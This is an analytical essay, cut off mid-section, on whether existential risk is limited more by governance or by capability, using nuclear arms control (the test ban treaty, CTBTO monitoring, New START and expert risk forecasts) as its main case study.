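# Is Existential Security Limited by Governance or by Capability?

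## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

Existential security is a condition in which the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential: extinction, a worldwide collapse with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out.

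The requirement that risk "stays low" matters a great deal. In a worked example from the book, a risk that holds steady at 1 per cent per century leaves humanity another hundred centuries on average. If the risk starts at 1 per cent but shrinks by a tenth each century, the chance that the catastrophe never comes is better than 90 per cent, because the risks for all future centuries add up to only 10 per cent. Something therefore has to keep reducing the risk long after the people who first worried about it have died. In an essay of the same year, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, Ord accordingly calls for commitments by which people would govern themselves in the future.

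Ord thinks the world is far from existential security, and puts the existential risk for this century at about one in six. Following the astronomer Carl Sagan, he argues that humanity's power has grown very fast and its wisdom slowly, if at all. He writes that humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. Coordination depends on relations between people and between states, while foresight depends at least partly on knowledge, and better science could supply some of it. How much more intelligence would help therefore depends heavily on which of these two shortages does more damage.

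Nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, the hazards people know best, remain dangerous even though scientists, engineers and diplomats have worked out many ways to reduce them. One explanation is that governance is missing, meaning the agreements, laws, institutions and political decisions that determine whether and how people use what they know. If so, governments already have more capability, meaning the knowledge, technology and problem-solving power available against a hazard, than they use. More capable AI would then improve safety less than its advocates say, unless it also changed how people and states cooperate.

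### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. For the gravest hazards, people already know measures that would greatly reduce the risk.
2. Those measures go unused, or far too little used, for reasons of governance.
3. Additional capability would neither remove those reasons nor open a way round them.
4. Therefore more intelligence alone adds little safety.

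The premise about additional capability is easy to leave out, but the conclusion does not follow without it. For example, a town that floods every spring might have a good drainage plan that has gone unused for years because two councils are arguing over the bill. This is a clear failure of governance, but a cheap new pump that either council could buy by itself would still keep the town dry.

The claim also includes the word "alone", so someone can accept the whole argument and still expect a great deal from an AI system that helps the two councils settle.

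This idea predates the current interest in AI. The ecologist Garrett Hardin opened his 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource ruin it by each taking a little more, with problems that have no technical solution. He defined a technical solution, as quoted on the wiki site Fandom, as a change in scientific technique that requires little or no change in human values. Two decades earlier, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had gone further, concluding from the atomic bomb that humanity needed a global government to survive, as Ord recalls.

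### What one more unit would change

A bottleneck is the input that would reduce a risk most if it were increased while the other inputs stayed the same. The definition depends on the effect of adding one more unit of an input rather than on the input's total contribution. Modern medicine may owe far more to research than to administration, but a hospital with no nurses on the night shift would benefit more from hiring some than from another journal article.

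What the next unit of capability does depends on how capability and governance are related, and there are three possibilities.

Governance and capability may each be useless without the other. Suppose safety equals the smaller of the two and, on a common scale, capability is 8 and governance is 3. Safety is then 3. Raising governance to 4 would raise safety to 4, but raising capability to 9 would change nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a relation of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he notes that assessing a risk lowers it only if the assessment leads to some other countermeasure.

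Governance and capability may also be able to replace each other, as the pump replaced the agreement between the councils. Bostrom also allows that a dangerous technology stops threatening civilisation once people can afford a protective technology that contains the damage. Governance replaces capability when a ban on a dangerous activity makes it unnecessary to find a remedy.

Alternatively, governance and capability may each produce the other. A government produces capability when it pays for research, and Bostrom suggests that better surveillance might make it easier for parties to an arms-reduction treaty to check that the others are complying. But capability can also destroy governance. Bostrom thinks it equally plausible that stronger domestic surveillance would make conflict between states worse, and he points out that the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda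 lay behind the bloodiest wars in history.

A little notation shows how the three relations bear on the argument. Write S for safety, C for capability and G for governance. The full effect of a little more capability is

dS/dC = ∂S/∂C + (∂S/∂G) × (dG/dC).

The first term is the effect of capability on safety with governance held fixed. The second is its effect through governance, which is how much governance changes as capability rises, multiplied by how much safety each unit of governance adds. More intelligence adds little safety only if the sum of the two terms is small. If governance is the bottleneck, ∂S/∂G is large, so even a modest effect of capability on governance adds a lot of safety. The stronger the evidence that governance is the bottleneck, the more the argument's conclusion depends on whether AI can improve governance.

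The definition of a bottleneck doesn't account for how hard each factor is to increase. If a unit of governance takes fifty years of diplomacy and a unit of capability takes one year of engineering, a person with limited time may achieve more through engineering, provided that the added capability does some good.

### The different failures of governance

People use "governance" for several kinds of failure that have little in common except that no laboratory could fix them directly. Many are coordination failures, in which every party would prefer another outcome that they could reach together, but none can escape the current one by acting alone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper written with AI assistance that draws on established game theory, gives five conditions for such a failure: several actors decide independently; each can do something that harms the rest;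 each gains by doing it whatever the others do; all would be better off if all held back; and nobody can easily enforce restraint.

Dasdan also summarises the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who stressed in 1980 that such dilemmas persist even when everyone fully understands the harm. This is probably the best theoretical reason to doubt that the problem is a lack of intelligence, since the players have made no mistake that a cleverer player would correct. But cooperation can hold when the same players meet repeatedly, provided they are patient, the game has no fixed end and each can see what the others do. Technology can help with the last condition.

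In free riding, the most familiar coordination failure, a party enjoys a shared benefit and leaves others to provide it. To show how little temptation this takes, Bostrom imagines an action that would save each person who takes it a fraction of a year's income, but would devastate civilisation if half the world took it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent, that would avert disaster only if the saving were between 1 and 2 per cent.

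A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit all sides but fails because one side cannot assure the others that it will keep to the deal later. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed how this problem affects states. When one state arms to defend itself, its neighbours become afraid and arm too, leaving them all less secure. According to Dasdan's summary, Jervis held that this happens even among states that all prefer peace, because no higher authority can enforce their promises. Verification is the usual remedy, and this seems to be the failure of governance that better technology could help with most.

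Sometimes, though, no deal would make every party better off, because their interests conflict and at least one of them prefers things as they are. A government that believes its nuclear weapons keep it safe will not see disarmament as a deal it wants but cannot reach. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the history of the atomic bomb, weighs the long-run danger of relying on such weapons against the benefit that people perceive in them. More information might change a government's mind about that benefit or confirm its existing view.

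Even when the parties want to act, there may be no institution with the task, staff or legal power to do so. Ord's example is that most of the people affected by today's decisions are not yet born and have no vote. Wales has a commissioner for future generations who can question the government and demand answers, but most countries have no such office.

That leaves weak political will, where a government could act, would gain by acting and still does not.

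The labels matter because each points to a different remedy, and scholars disagree about which label fits even a hazard as well studied as climate change. Sekeris (2015), in *Tragedy of the Climate Commons*, attributes the world's failure on climate change to the structure of a shared resource, not to insane or irrational leaders. Patt, in *Beyond the tragedy of the commons*, objects that this account rests on assumptions about facts and values, and misleads policymakers where those assumptions do not hold. Both are writing about governance, but a reader convinced by Sekeris will look for a binding agreement between states, while one who sides with Patt may look first at how economies move from one technology to the next.

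### Why political will is weak

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, starts his account of weak will from psychology. According to CSER's summary of his Cambridge lecture, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, societies can escape ordinary tragedies of the commons because they suffer the harm, learn from it and organise. Rare global catastrophes are different, and Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, gives three reasons why people neglect them. People judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, and there are no examples of an event that has never happened. Their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims. The threat of punishment or damages also does little to deter someone whose mistake could ruin the courts that would impose them.

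Wiener also observes that the public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers, while experts worry more about "uncommons" risks. This bears directly on the argument about capability, because it implies that the knowledge exists but doesn't reach the people who vote and govern. Yet Wiener also holds that the strongest case for acting early is the inability to learn from experience, which is a kind of limit on knowledge. A simulation vivid enough to stand in for the missing experience would be a product of capability.

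Nathan Sears, a political scientist who died in 2023, focused instead on relations between states. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) gave the term his own meaning, a framework for security policy that protects humankind as a whole by means that include both capabilities and mutual restraint. His dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, asked why states do not mobilise the will and the resources to neutralise threats to human survival. He built on securitisation theory, in which an issue becomes a security matter when leaders successfully present it as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. "Macrosecuritisation" is the same process carried out on behalf of all humanity. Sears found that it repeatedly fails, and that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree or are rivals, since no world body has the authority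 to act in their place.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, similarly argues that, in the case of nuclear weapons, the strategic culture of rival great powers has shaped the language of national security and crowded out thinking about common survival. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, agree that every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far, but they call the existing explanations disparate and ad hoc.

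Wiener's and Sears's accounts are not strictly rivals, but they imply different responses to a disaster that everyone has just lived through. On Wiener's account, the disaster should raise political will, at least for a while, whereas on Sears's it will change little while the great powers remain at odds.

### Bostrom's case that some hazards need governance

Bostrom's 2019 paper contains the strongest statement that governance is indispensable against some hazards. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of fissile material, which is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed eventually, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Nobody could have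 removed all the glass and metal from the world, and among millions of people, a few would have used the method. Physics, rather than any policy, prevented this outcome.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals on their territory from doing what nearly everyone condemns. There is no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests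 are at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

Besides empowering a lone fanatic, a technology might reward whichever state strikes first, or reward billions of people for small harms that add up. Bostrom argues that in all these cases, greater caution by a single actor helps little or not at all. Stabilising the world in general would take very effective policing within states and strong governance between them. The reasoning does not apply to one kind of vulnerability he describes, in which a technology carries a hidden danger and even perfectly coordinated actors would go ahead because they did not know about it.

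Bostrom takes his real-world evidence from the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real. The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. Eliminating all or most of them would have cut the risk substantially and, by his figures, saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Bostrom admits that a greater danger might have prompted a greater effort, but he thinks this is too uncertain to rely on when the fate of civilisation is at stake, partly because agreements can take decades and a new technology may leave much less time.

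He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he declines to judge whether the remedy would be worth having, since a world authority or universal surveillance could serve a tyrant. Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a related worry against Sears in *Existential security*, asking in the subtitle whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

Another weakness is that part of the reasoning is true by definition. Bostrom defines the default condition partly by the absence of any reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and he calls the first-strike problem "trivial" once effective global governance exists. But governance that could not solve that problem would not count as effective. His account of the incentives explains the problem, and the word "governance" adds nothing to that explanation.

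### Two objections, and three questions for the cases

That weakness is one instance of a general objection, which is that "lack of political will" can be circular. Suppose a government declines to build a vaccine stockpile. An observer concludes that it lacked the will and, when asked for evidence, points to the missing stockpile. Anyone can explain any unused measure this way, including one that was too expensive or did not work, and an explanation that no fact could contradict is worth very little. Evidence of the obstacle is needed beyond the fact that the measure was not used, and three questions about each hazard can provide it.

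One test of the argument is whether an affordable and effective measure existed. This has to be judged by what people knew and could pay for at the time, since almost everything looks obvious in hindsight. If the measure was unproven or ruinously expensive, a lack of capability was at least part of the problem, and the case counts against the argument.

A good explanation of why an available capability went unused names an actor and a decision, such as a parliament that voted down a treaty, a state that refused inspectors, or a ministry that had no mandate. It should also identify the kind of failure, because free riding and a clash of interests produce different evidence. A free rider wants the agreement to exist but hopes others will provide what it requires, whereas a party with opposed interests does not want the agreement at all.

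The closest thing to an experiment is a historical case in which either technology or governance improved and the other did not. If technology improved under unchanged institutions and the danger fell, capability was the bottleneck. If the danger persisted until governments reached an agreement, governance was the bottleneck. The two are seldom so easy to separate. For instance, a cheap substitute for a harmful product can lead governments to sign a treaty they would otherwise have refused, in which case capability has helped to produce governance.

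The choice of cases can also bias the result. People have mostly stopped worrying about hazards that technology could remove without anyone's cooperation. The hazards that remain will look like political failures even if capability has supplied most of today's safety. A fair test therefore needs to include hazards that people brought under control as well as those that are still dangerous.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that designing institutions is itself cognitive work, so the distinction between capability and governance may not hold. Bostrom counts "institutional designs" as technology, alongside machines and scientific ideas. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *The Precipice* (2020), Ord says that protecting humanity would not be that hard if it were a "single player game", which sounds like a pure form of the argument from governance. But he adds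 that wisdom includes thinking better collectively, for example through institutions that overcome tragedies of the commons between states. In his essay, he asks how one might give future generations a chamber of parliament that no present interest could capture. This is a design problem, and perhaps a very clever designer could solve it.

A defender of the argument can answer that drafting a treaty is the easy part because it takes only thought. Ratification in the United States requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and a senator who understands the text perfectly may still vote against it. This is a good answer, but a better draft might win that senator's vote. Experiments on whether more intelligent agents cooperate better provide some evidence of how often that happens.

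## Nuclear weapons: the test ban and the end of New START

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, which would have made it much harder for either to develop new kinds of bomb. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban required on-site inspections, but inspectors could also spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that each figure was a government's political judgement of how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and they never reached a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which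 were the ones that required intrusive inspections.

Later events make the test ban a fairly good historical experiment. If poor seismology was what prevented a full ban in 1963, better seismology should have led to one. Seismology improved greatly, and in 1996 governments finished a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small, but thirty years later it is still not in force.

### How the monitoring network works

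Better science did help produce the 1996 text. Daley recounts that an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the treaty's monitoring system. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) now runs that system from Vienna. According to the CTBTO (2026), 307 of the 337 planned facilities have been certified and are operating.

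The stations collect four kinds of evidence. Seismic stations record ground vibrations. Hydroacoustic stations detect sound under water, where it carries so far that a few stations can cover the oceans. Infrasound stations pick up pressure waves in the air too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and some also sample it for radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test chamber. The first three kinds of station can detect an explosion, but only radioactive material shows that it was nuclear.

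Seismic stations are the main tool for detecting underground tests, and *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how they are used. At each station, software flags a detection when the ratio of the short-term average signal to the long-term average passes a set level. Other software then searches for a single place and time that would explain the detections at several stations, and human analysts review the result. Many stations are arrays of sensors spread over a few hundred metres to tens of kilometres, and combining the sensors' readings suppresses background noise. In theory, sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 sensors make a station four times as sensitive as one, although the real gain is smaller.

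The CTBTO (2026) said on 6 February that the network can detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield. The network detected all six tests that North Korea declared. At known test sites it may detect much smaller explosions, because analysts can compare a new signal with records of past explosions there. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which put the possible limit there at a few tons or less.

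### Why the ban is still not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. In all, 178 states have ratified it, but nine of the 44 have not: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt.

The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratifying the test ban treaty in October 1999, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection, and that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons to be sure they worked. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, but Vladimir Putin withdrew the ratification in November 2023, saying that Russia's position should match that of the United States. On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States, which had kept to a voluntary moratorium since 1992, would resume testing "on an equal basis"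 with other countries.

The senators' worry about small tests was partly technical, so it would be unfair to call their vote purely a failure of will. Both supporters and opponents of a ban made technical claims, but the science did not determine how much risk was too much. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, gives the example of cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. Opponents could assume that a cheating state would get everything right, and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as fatal to the ban. Supporters could stress the difficulty of the technique and the consequences of being caught.

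The test ban treaty's provisions for on-site inspection also have no legal effect until the treaty enters into force. The lack of inspections began to matter in practice in February 2026.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under-secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He alleged that China had used decoupling to hide its testing. Liang notes that Washington had voiced "concerns" in 2019 about Chinese testing, but had never before directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the treaty. A second US official, Christopher Yeaw, later said the event occurred at 9:18 GMT and had a magnitude of 2.75. According to WBHM's public-radio report *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, he places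 the source at Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 450 miles from the station in Kazakhstan that recorded it, and sees "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

Nobody outside the US government has been able to confirm this. The CTBTO first replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later it added that there had been two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, far too small for it to judge their cause. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute, puts both well over 100 kilometres from the test site. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region whose shape could fit an explosion. It warned that natural earthquakes can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and that it could neither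 confirm nor refute the claim. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from a Washington think tank, reports no sign of a test in satellite images but calls the public evidence inconclusive.

China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests. One of its ambassadors, quoted by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), cited the CTBTO's first reply as a refutation. The reply does not refute the accusation, because the network could not have identified an explosion as small as the alleged one.

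Better technology can add many more detections to a dispute like this, as Kitov's preprint shows. He reprocessed three days of data from the region with a newer method, waveform cross-correlation, in which software searches the record for signals that resemble a past event at almost the same place. The method can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. The official bulletin lists one event for those days, at magnitude 3.87, which Kitov thinks is too strong for anyone to mistake for the alleged test. His software found 30 events. He attributes most of them to open-pit mining and other industry, based on the hours at which they occurred, and presents none as a nuclear test. Analysts have not yet reviewed any of them.

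A more sensitive network therefore detects more events that need explaining, and some of these can only be explained by an on-site inspection, which the CTBTO cannot carry out. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament centre in Vienna, states that the CTBTO cannot pursue the American claim further without such inspections and the treaty's procedures for consultation and clarification, and that the claim becomes harder to resolve as time passes.

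Inspections would depend on good seismology, because the treaty limits each search area to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. By the CTBTO's coordinates, the two events of 2020 were nearly 60 kilometres apart, so one inspection could not have covered both.

### How much a small test could hide

Monitoring can still miss very small tests. Liang summarises a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, in which the best decoupling on record, in a salt dome, cut an explosion's apparent yield by a factor of 70. In hard rock the factor is only 20 to 40, and China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite or other rock. A 300-ton explosion there would therefore look like one of 8 to 15 tons. That is far below the network's general detection threshold but perhaps still large enough for analysts to detect at a site whose past explosions they have on record,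 although proving what caused a signal is harder than detecting it.

Kitov is somewhat more worried. He notes that the Soviet Union once hid a decoupled test from every seismic station outside its borders, and he calculates that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could conceal an explosion of around a kiloton. But radioactive gas may leak through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test, and complete containment would need thick layers of salt.

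The military value of a hidden test depends on its size. According to the Academies, explosions under 100 tons are useful for safety tests and for simple low-yield weapons. With explosions between 100 tons and a kiloton, a state could pursue better implosion designs and check some untested ones. If the alleged test barely started a chain reaction, China would have learned much less from it.

The senators who opposed the treaty had a real concern, and a senator who believes that China tests at yields of a few hundred tons while the United States abstains has a reasonable complaint. But refusing to ratify does nothing to close the gap in detection, and it blocks the inspections that would narrow it. More sensitive instruments would also help, and here capability and governance depend on each other.

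### What New START did

The test ban restricts the development of nuclear weapons, while New START limited their number. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy no more than 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to carry them. It was the last in a series of agreements that began in 1972.

Twice a year, the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with the location and identifying number of each, and they notified each other when items moved. They could roughly check the lists by satellite, and each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. On a typical visit to a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted the objects on its front end, which were covered to hide their shape.

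This works because a country that cheats cannot know where the inspectors will look. Suppose one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared. Ten random checks would miss all of the overloaded missiles about 35 per cent of the time, but fifty checks would miss them all only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect its limits. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, he argued that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the limits for one more year. Trump at first called this a good idea but did not take it up, and the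 treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and issued a joint declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and did not mention a treaty, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) calls the result useful but badly insufficient. In 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, made the same statement about nuclear war and included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, which the Shenzhen declaration omits. The five have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters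 since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament. Kimball found no arms-control negotiations under way in any format.

New START ended because of government decisions, above all Putin's suspension in 2023 and Trump's choice to let the offer of a further year lapse. It did not end for lack of capability, since the United States and Russia had a working inspection system and had used it for most of a decade. But each government had reasons for its decisions beyond carelessness or ill will.

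### The reasons each government gives

The American reason is the growth of China's arsenal. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio says that China's stockpile has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and will pass 1,000 by 2030. When negotiators set the limit at 1,550 warheads, Russia was the only rival with an arsenal of about that size. A US president may soon have to deter two such rivals, perhaps at the same time, and a limit that binds only the United States and Russia would leave China free to catch up. Woolf (2026), in *Four options for arms control after New START*, judges that even an informal promise to stay within the old limits might not serve American security if it came without monitoring or slowed the response to China. Putin's offer covered the numerical limits but not a return to the data exchanges and notifications.

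China's ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, replied that his country would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because its nuclear forces are not on the scale of the American or Russian ones. China wants the United States and Russia to reduce their arsenals first, and it urged Washington to accept Putin's offer. A small arsenal also depends more on secrecy than a large one, since an enemy who knew where every missile was might hope to destroy them all.

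Russia objected to inspections during the war in Ukraine, and it shares an older complaint about missile defence with China. The two countries condemned the planned American "Golden Dome" shield, including its provision for disabling missiles before launch, in a 2025 joint statement summarised in Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*. If one side can block or pre-empt a retaliatory strike, the other side's agreed number of warheads deters less.

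Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, puts much of the blame on Moscow and Beijing, which he says rejected American offers of restraint on missile defence and several other weapons they had complained about. He still wants a new treaty with Russia, but one based on inspections and information-sharing, without numerical limits. That would suit a US government that wants to know what weapons Russia has while remaining free to build up its own against China.

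Taken together, these positions look less like a coordination failure than they did at first, because Washington may well prefer no limits to limits that leave out China, and Beijing prefers no limits to limits that freeze it in third place. A deal that all three would accept may still exist, perhaps one covering missile defence as well as warheads, but they would have to find it.

### Fearon's obstacles to a bargain

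In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon offers a way to classify the reasons states fail to make deals that would benefit them. He starts by asking why states go to war at all, since war is costly and there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each. One would win a war with probability 0.6, and a war would cost each side 0.1. The stronger state can expect 0.5 on average from fighting (0.6 less 0.1), so it should accept any share above that. The weaker state can expect 0.3, so it should be willing to concede up to 0.7. Any share for the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. In general, if the first state wins with probability p and the costs are a and b, acceptable shares for it run from p − a to p + b. This range is as wide as the two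 costs combined, so it exists as long as war costs either side anything.

Fearon gives three reasons why rational states might still fail to settle. Each may have private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to bluff. They may have a commitment problem, meaning that at least one of them cannot credibly promise to keep a deal. Or the stakes may be impossible to divide. He was writing about war, but his reasoning applies to arms limits, since an arms race is also expensive and dangerous for everyone in it.

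Better technology helps most with private information. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found fields of new missile silos in the Chinese desert that Beijing had not announced. But the discovery made Americans more worried about China and less willing to accept limits that did not include it, so revealing private information does not always make a deal more likely. Satellites also cannot show a government's resolve, such as how much it would risk over Taiwan.

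Technology helps only partly with commitment problems. Monitoring can reveal a breach early, which makes cheating less attractive and gives the other side time to respond. But inspections did not stop Putin from suspending New START, because no authority could make him continue. The shift in relative power makes commitment harder. If China expects to have 1,000 warheads by 2030, it has little reason to accept a ceiling near today's level, and even if it did, Washington could not be sure that a stronger China would keep to it.

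Indivisible stakes seem to matter least. Warheads are easy to count and trade, and Fearon thought that states can usually overcome indivisibility by linking issues or paying compensation. When leaders do treat something as indivisible, such as sovereignty over a territory, better sensors will not change their minds.

Verification can only make a deal safer for states that already want one. As Daley writes, it cannot "manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

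### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

A treaty limiting all nuclear warheads would need verification technology that governments do not yet have in usable form. New START counted warheads on deployed missiles and left out those in storage, of which the United States and Russia both have many. China has long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so a treaty that counted only deployed warheads would have missed most of its arsenal. To verify a limit on all warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead, for example before a country dismantles it and counts it toward its required reductions. Any measurement good enough to do this, such as a detailed reading of the object's radiation, may also reveal how the weapon works.

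In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way for inspectors to check that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Inspectors first need one warhead that they trust to be genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. The host country then secretly preloads sets of detectors with counts that, when added to those expected from neutrons passing through a genuine warhead, give every detector the same total. The inspectors choose which set to use on the trusted warhead and which on the object under test, so the host risks exposure if it prepares a false set for one of them. Neutrons then pass through both objects. If the objects match, every detector ends at the same total, and the inspectors learn nothing about what is inside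 them. In 2016 researchers demonstrated the principle on arrangements of metal cubes. Using it on real warheads, with equipment that two rival militaries both trust, is much harder.

Warhead confirmation is probably the clearest case in nuclear arms control where more capability would directly add safety. But a similar difficulty arises elsewhere. Daley reports Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state also exposes the other's weak points. AI could read satellite images and sensor records for inspectors much faster than people can, but it could also extract more secrets from the same access. Discussing possible agreements on AI, Daley argues that a government that fears this will offer less access. Better monitoring can therefore make agreement harder unless its designers also find a way to limit what it reveals.

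### What six policies might achieve

The first premise of the argument from governance is that people already know of measures that would greatly reduce the risk. For nuclear war, the best available test of this premise is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent.

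They then estimated how far each of six policies would lower that risk, and how likely governments were to adopt it if they had to decide within about three years. The crisis network would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk securely. In a failsafe review, each of those states would look for ways its own forces might launch by accident or mistake. The fissile material treaty would ban producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Ending "sole authority" would mean a US president could no longer order a nuclear launch alone.

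| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Test-ban treaty ratified | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End of US sole authority | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
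| Fissile material treaty signed | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

None of the six depends on a scientific discovery, and together they would roughly halve the risk. That supports the premise fairly well, though half the risk would remain. The low chances of adoption support the claim that governance is the obstacle. Governments could carry out much of a failsafe review alone, without having to trust each other, but the experts still gave it only a 15 per cent chance of adoption. The doubters said that North Korea and Israel were unlikely to take part and that states had little incentive to agree.

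The experts put the chance of a crisis network at 15 per cent, rising to 25 per cent if a non-profit organisation had $500 million to promote it. Their median estimate was that a network would cut the risk by 25 per cent. Multiplying that by the ten extra percentage points gives a crude estimate of the benefit: the money would lower the expected risk by only about 2.5 per cent of its current level.

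On these figures, ratifying the test ban would do little to reduce the risk. Thirty-nine per cent of the experts thought it would have no effect, which suggests that the long fight over verification has concerned a modest benefit. The 25 experts who considered a successor to New START thought it would do more, cutting the risk by 20 per cent, and gave it a 20 per cent chance of happening.

These are opinions, and mostly Western ones, since very few participants came from East Asia or Eastern Europe. Participants may also have treated a treaty partly as a sign that relations had already improved. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their questions about future events. The list also included no new technical safeguard, such as a better early-warning sensor, so the results cannot show whether governance or capability would do more.

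### Could AI expose hidden missiles?

More capability could also make nuclear war more likely. Deterrence depends on each side believing that some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. Submarines survive by hiding in the ocean, and mobile launchers by moving on land. If an enemy could track them all, a government might use its weapons early in a crisis for fear of losing them, and the enemy might be tempted to strike first. In the notation of the opening section, ∂S/∂C would then be negative.

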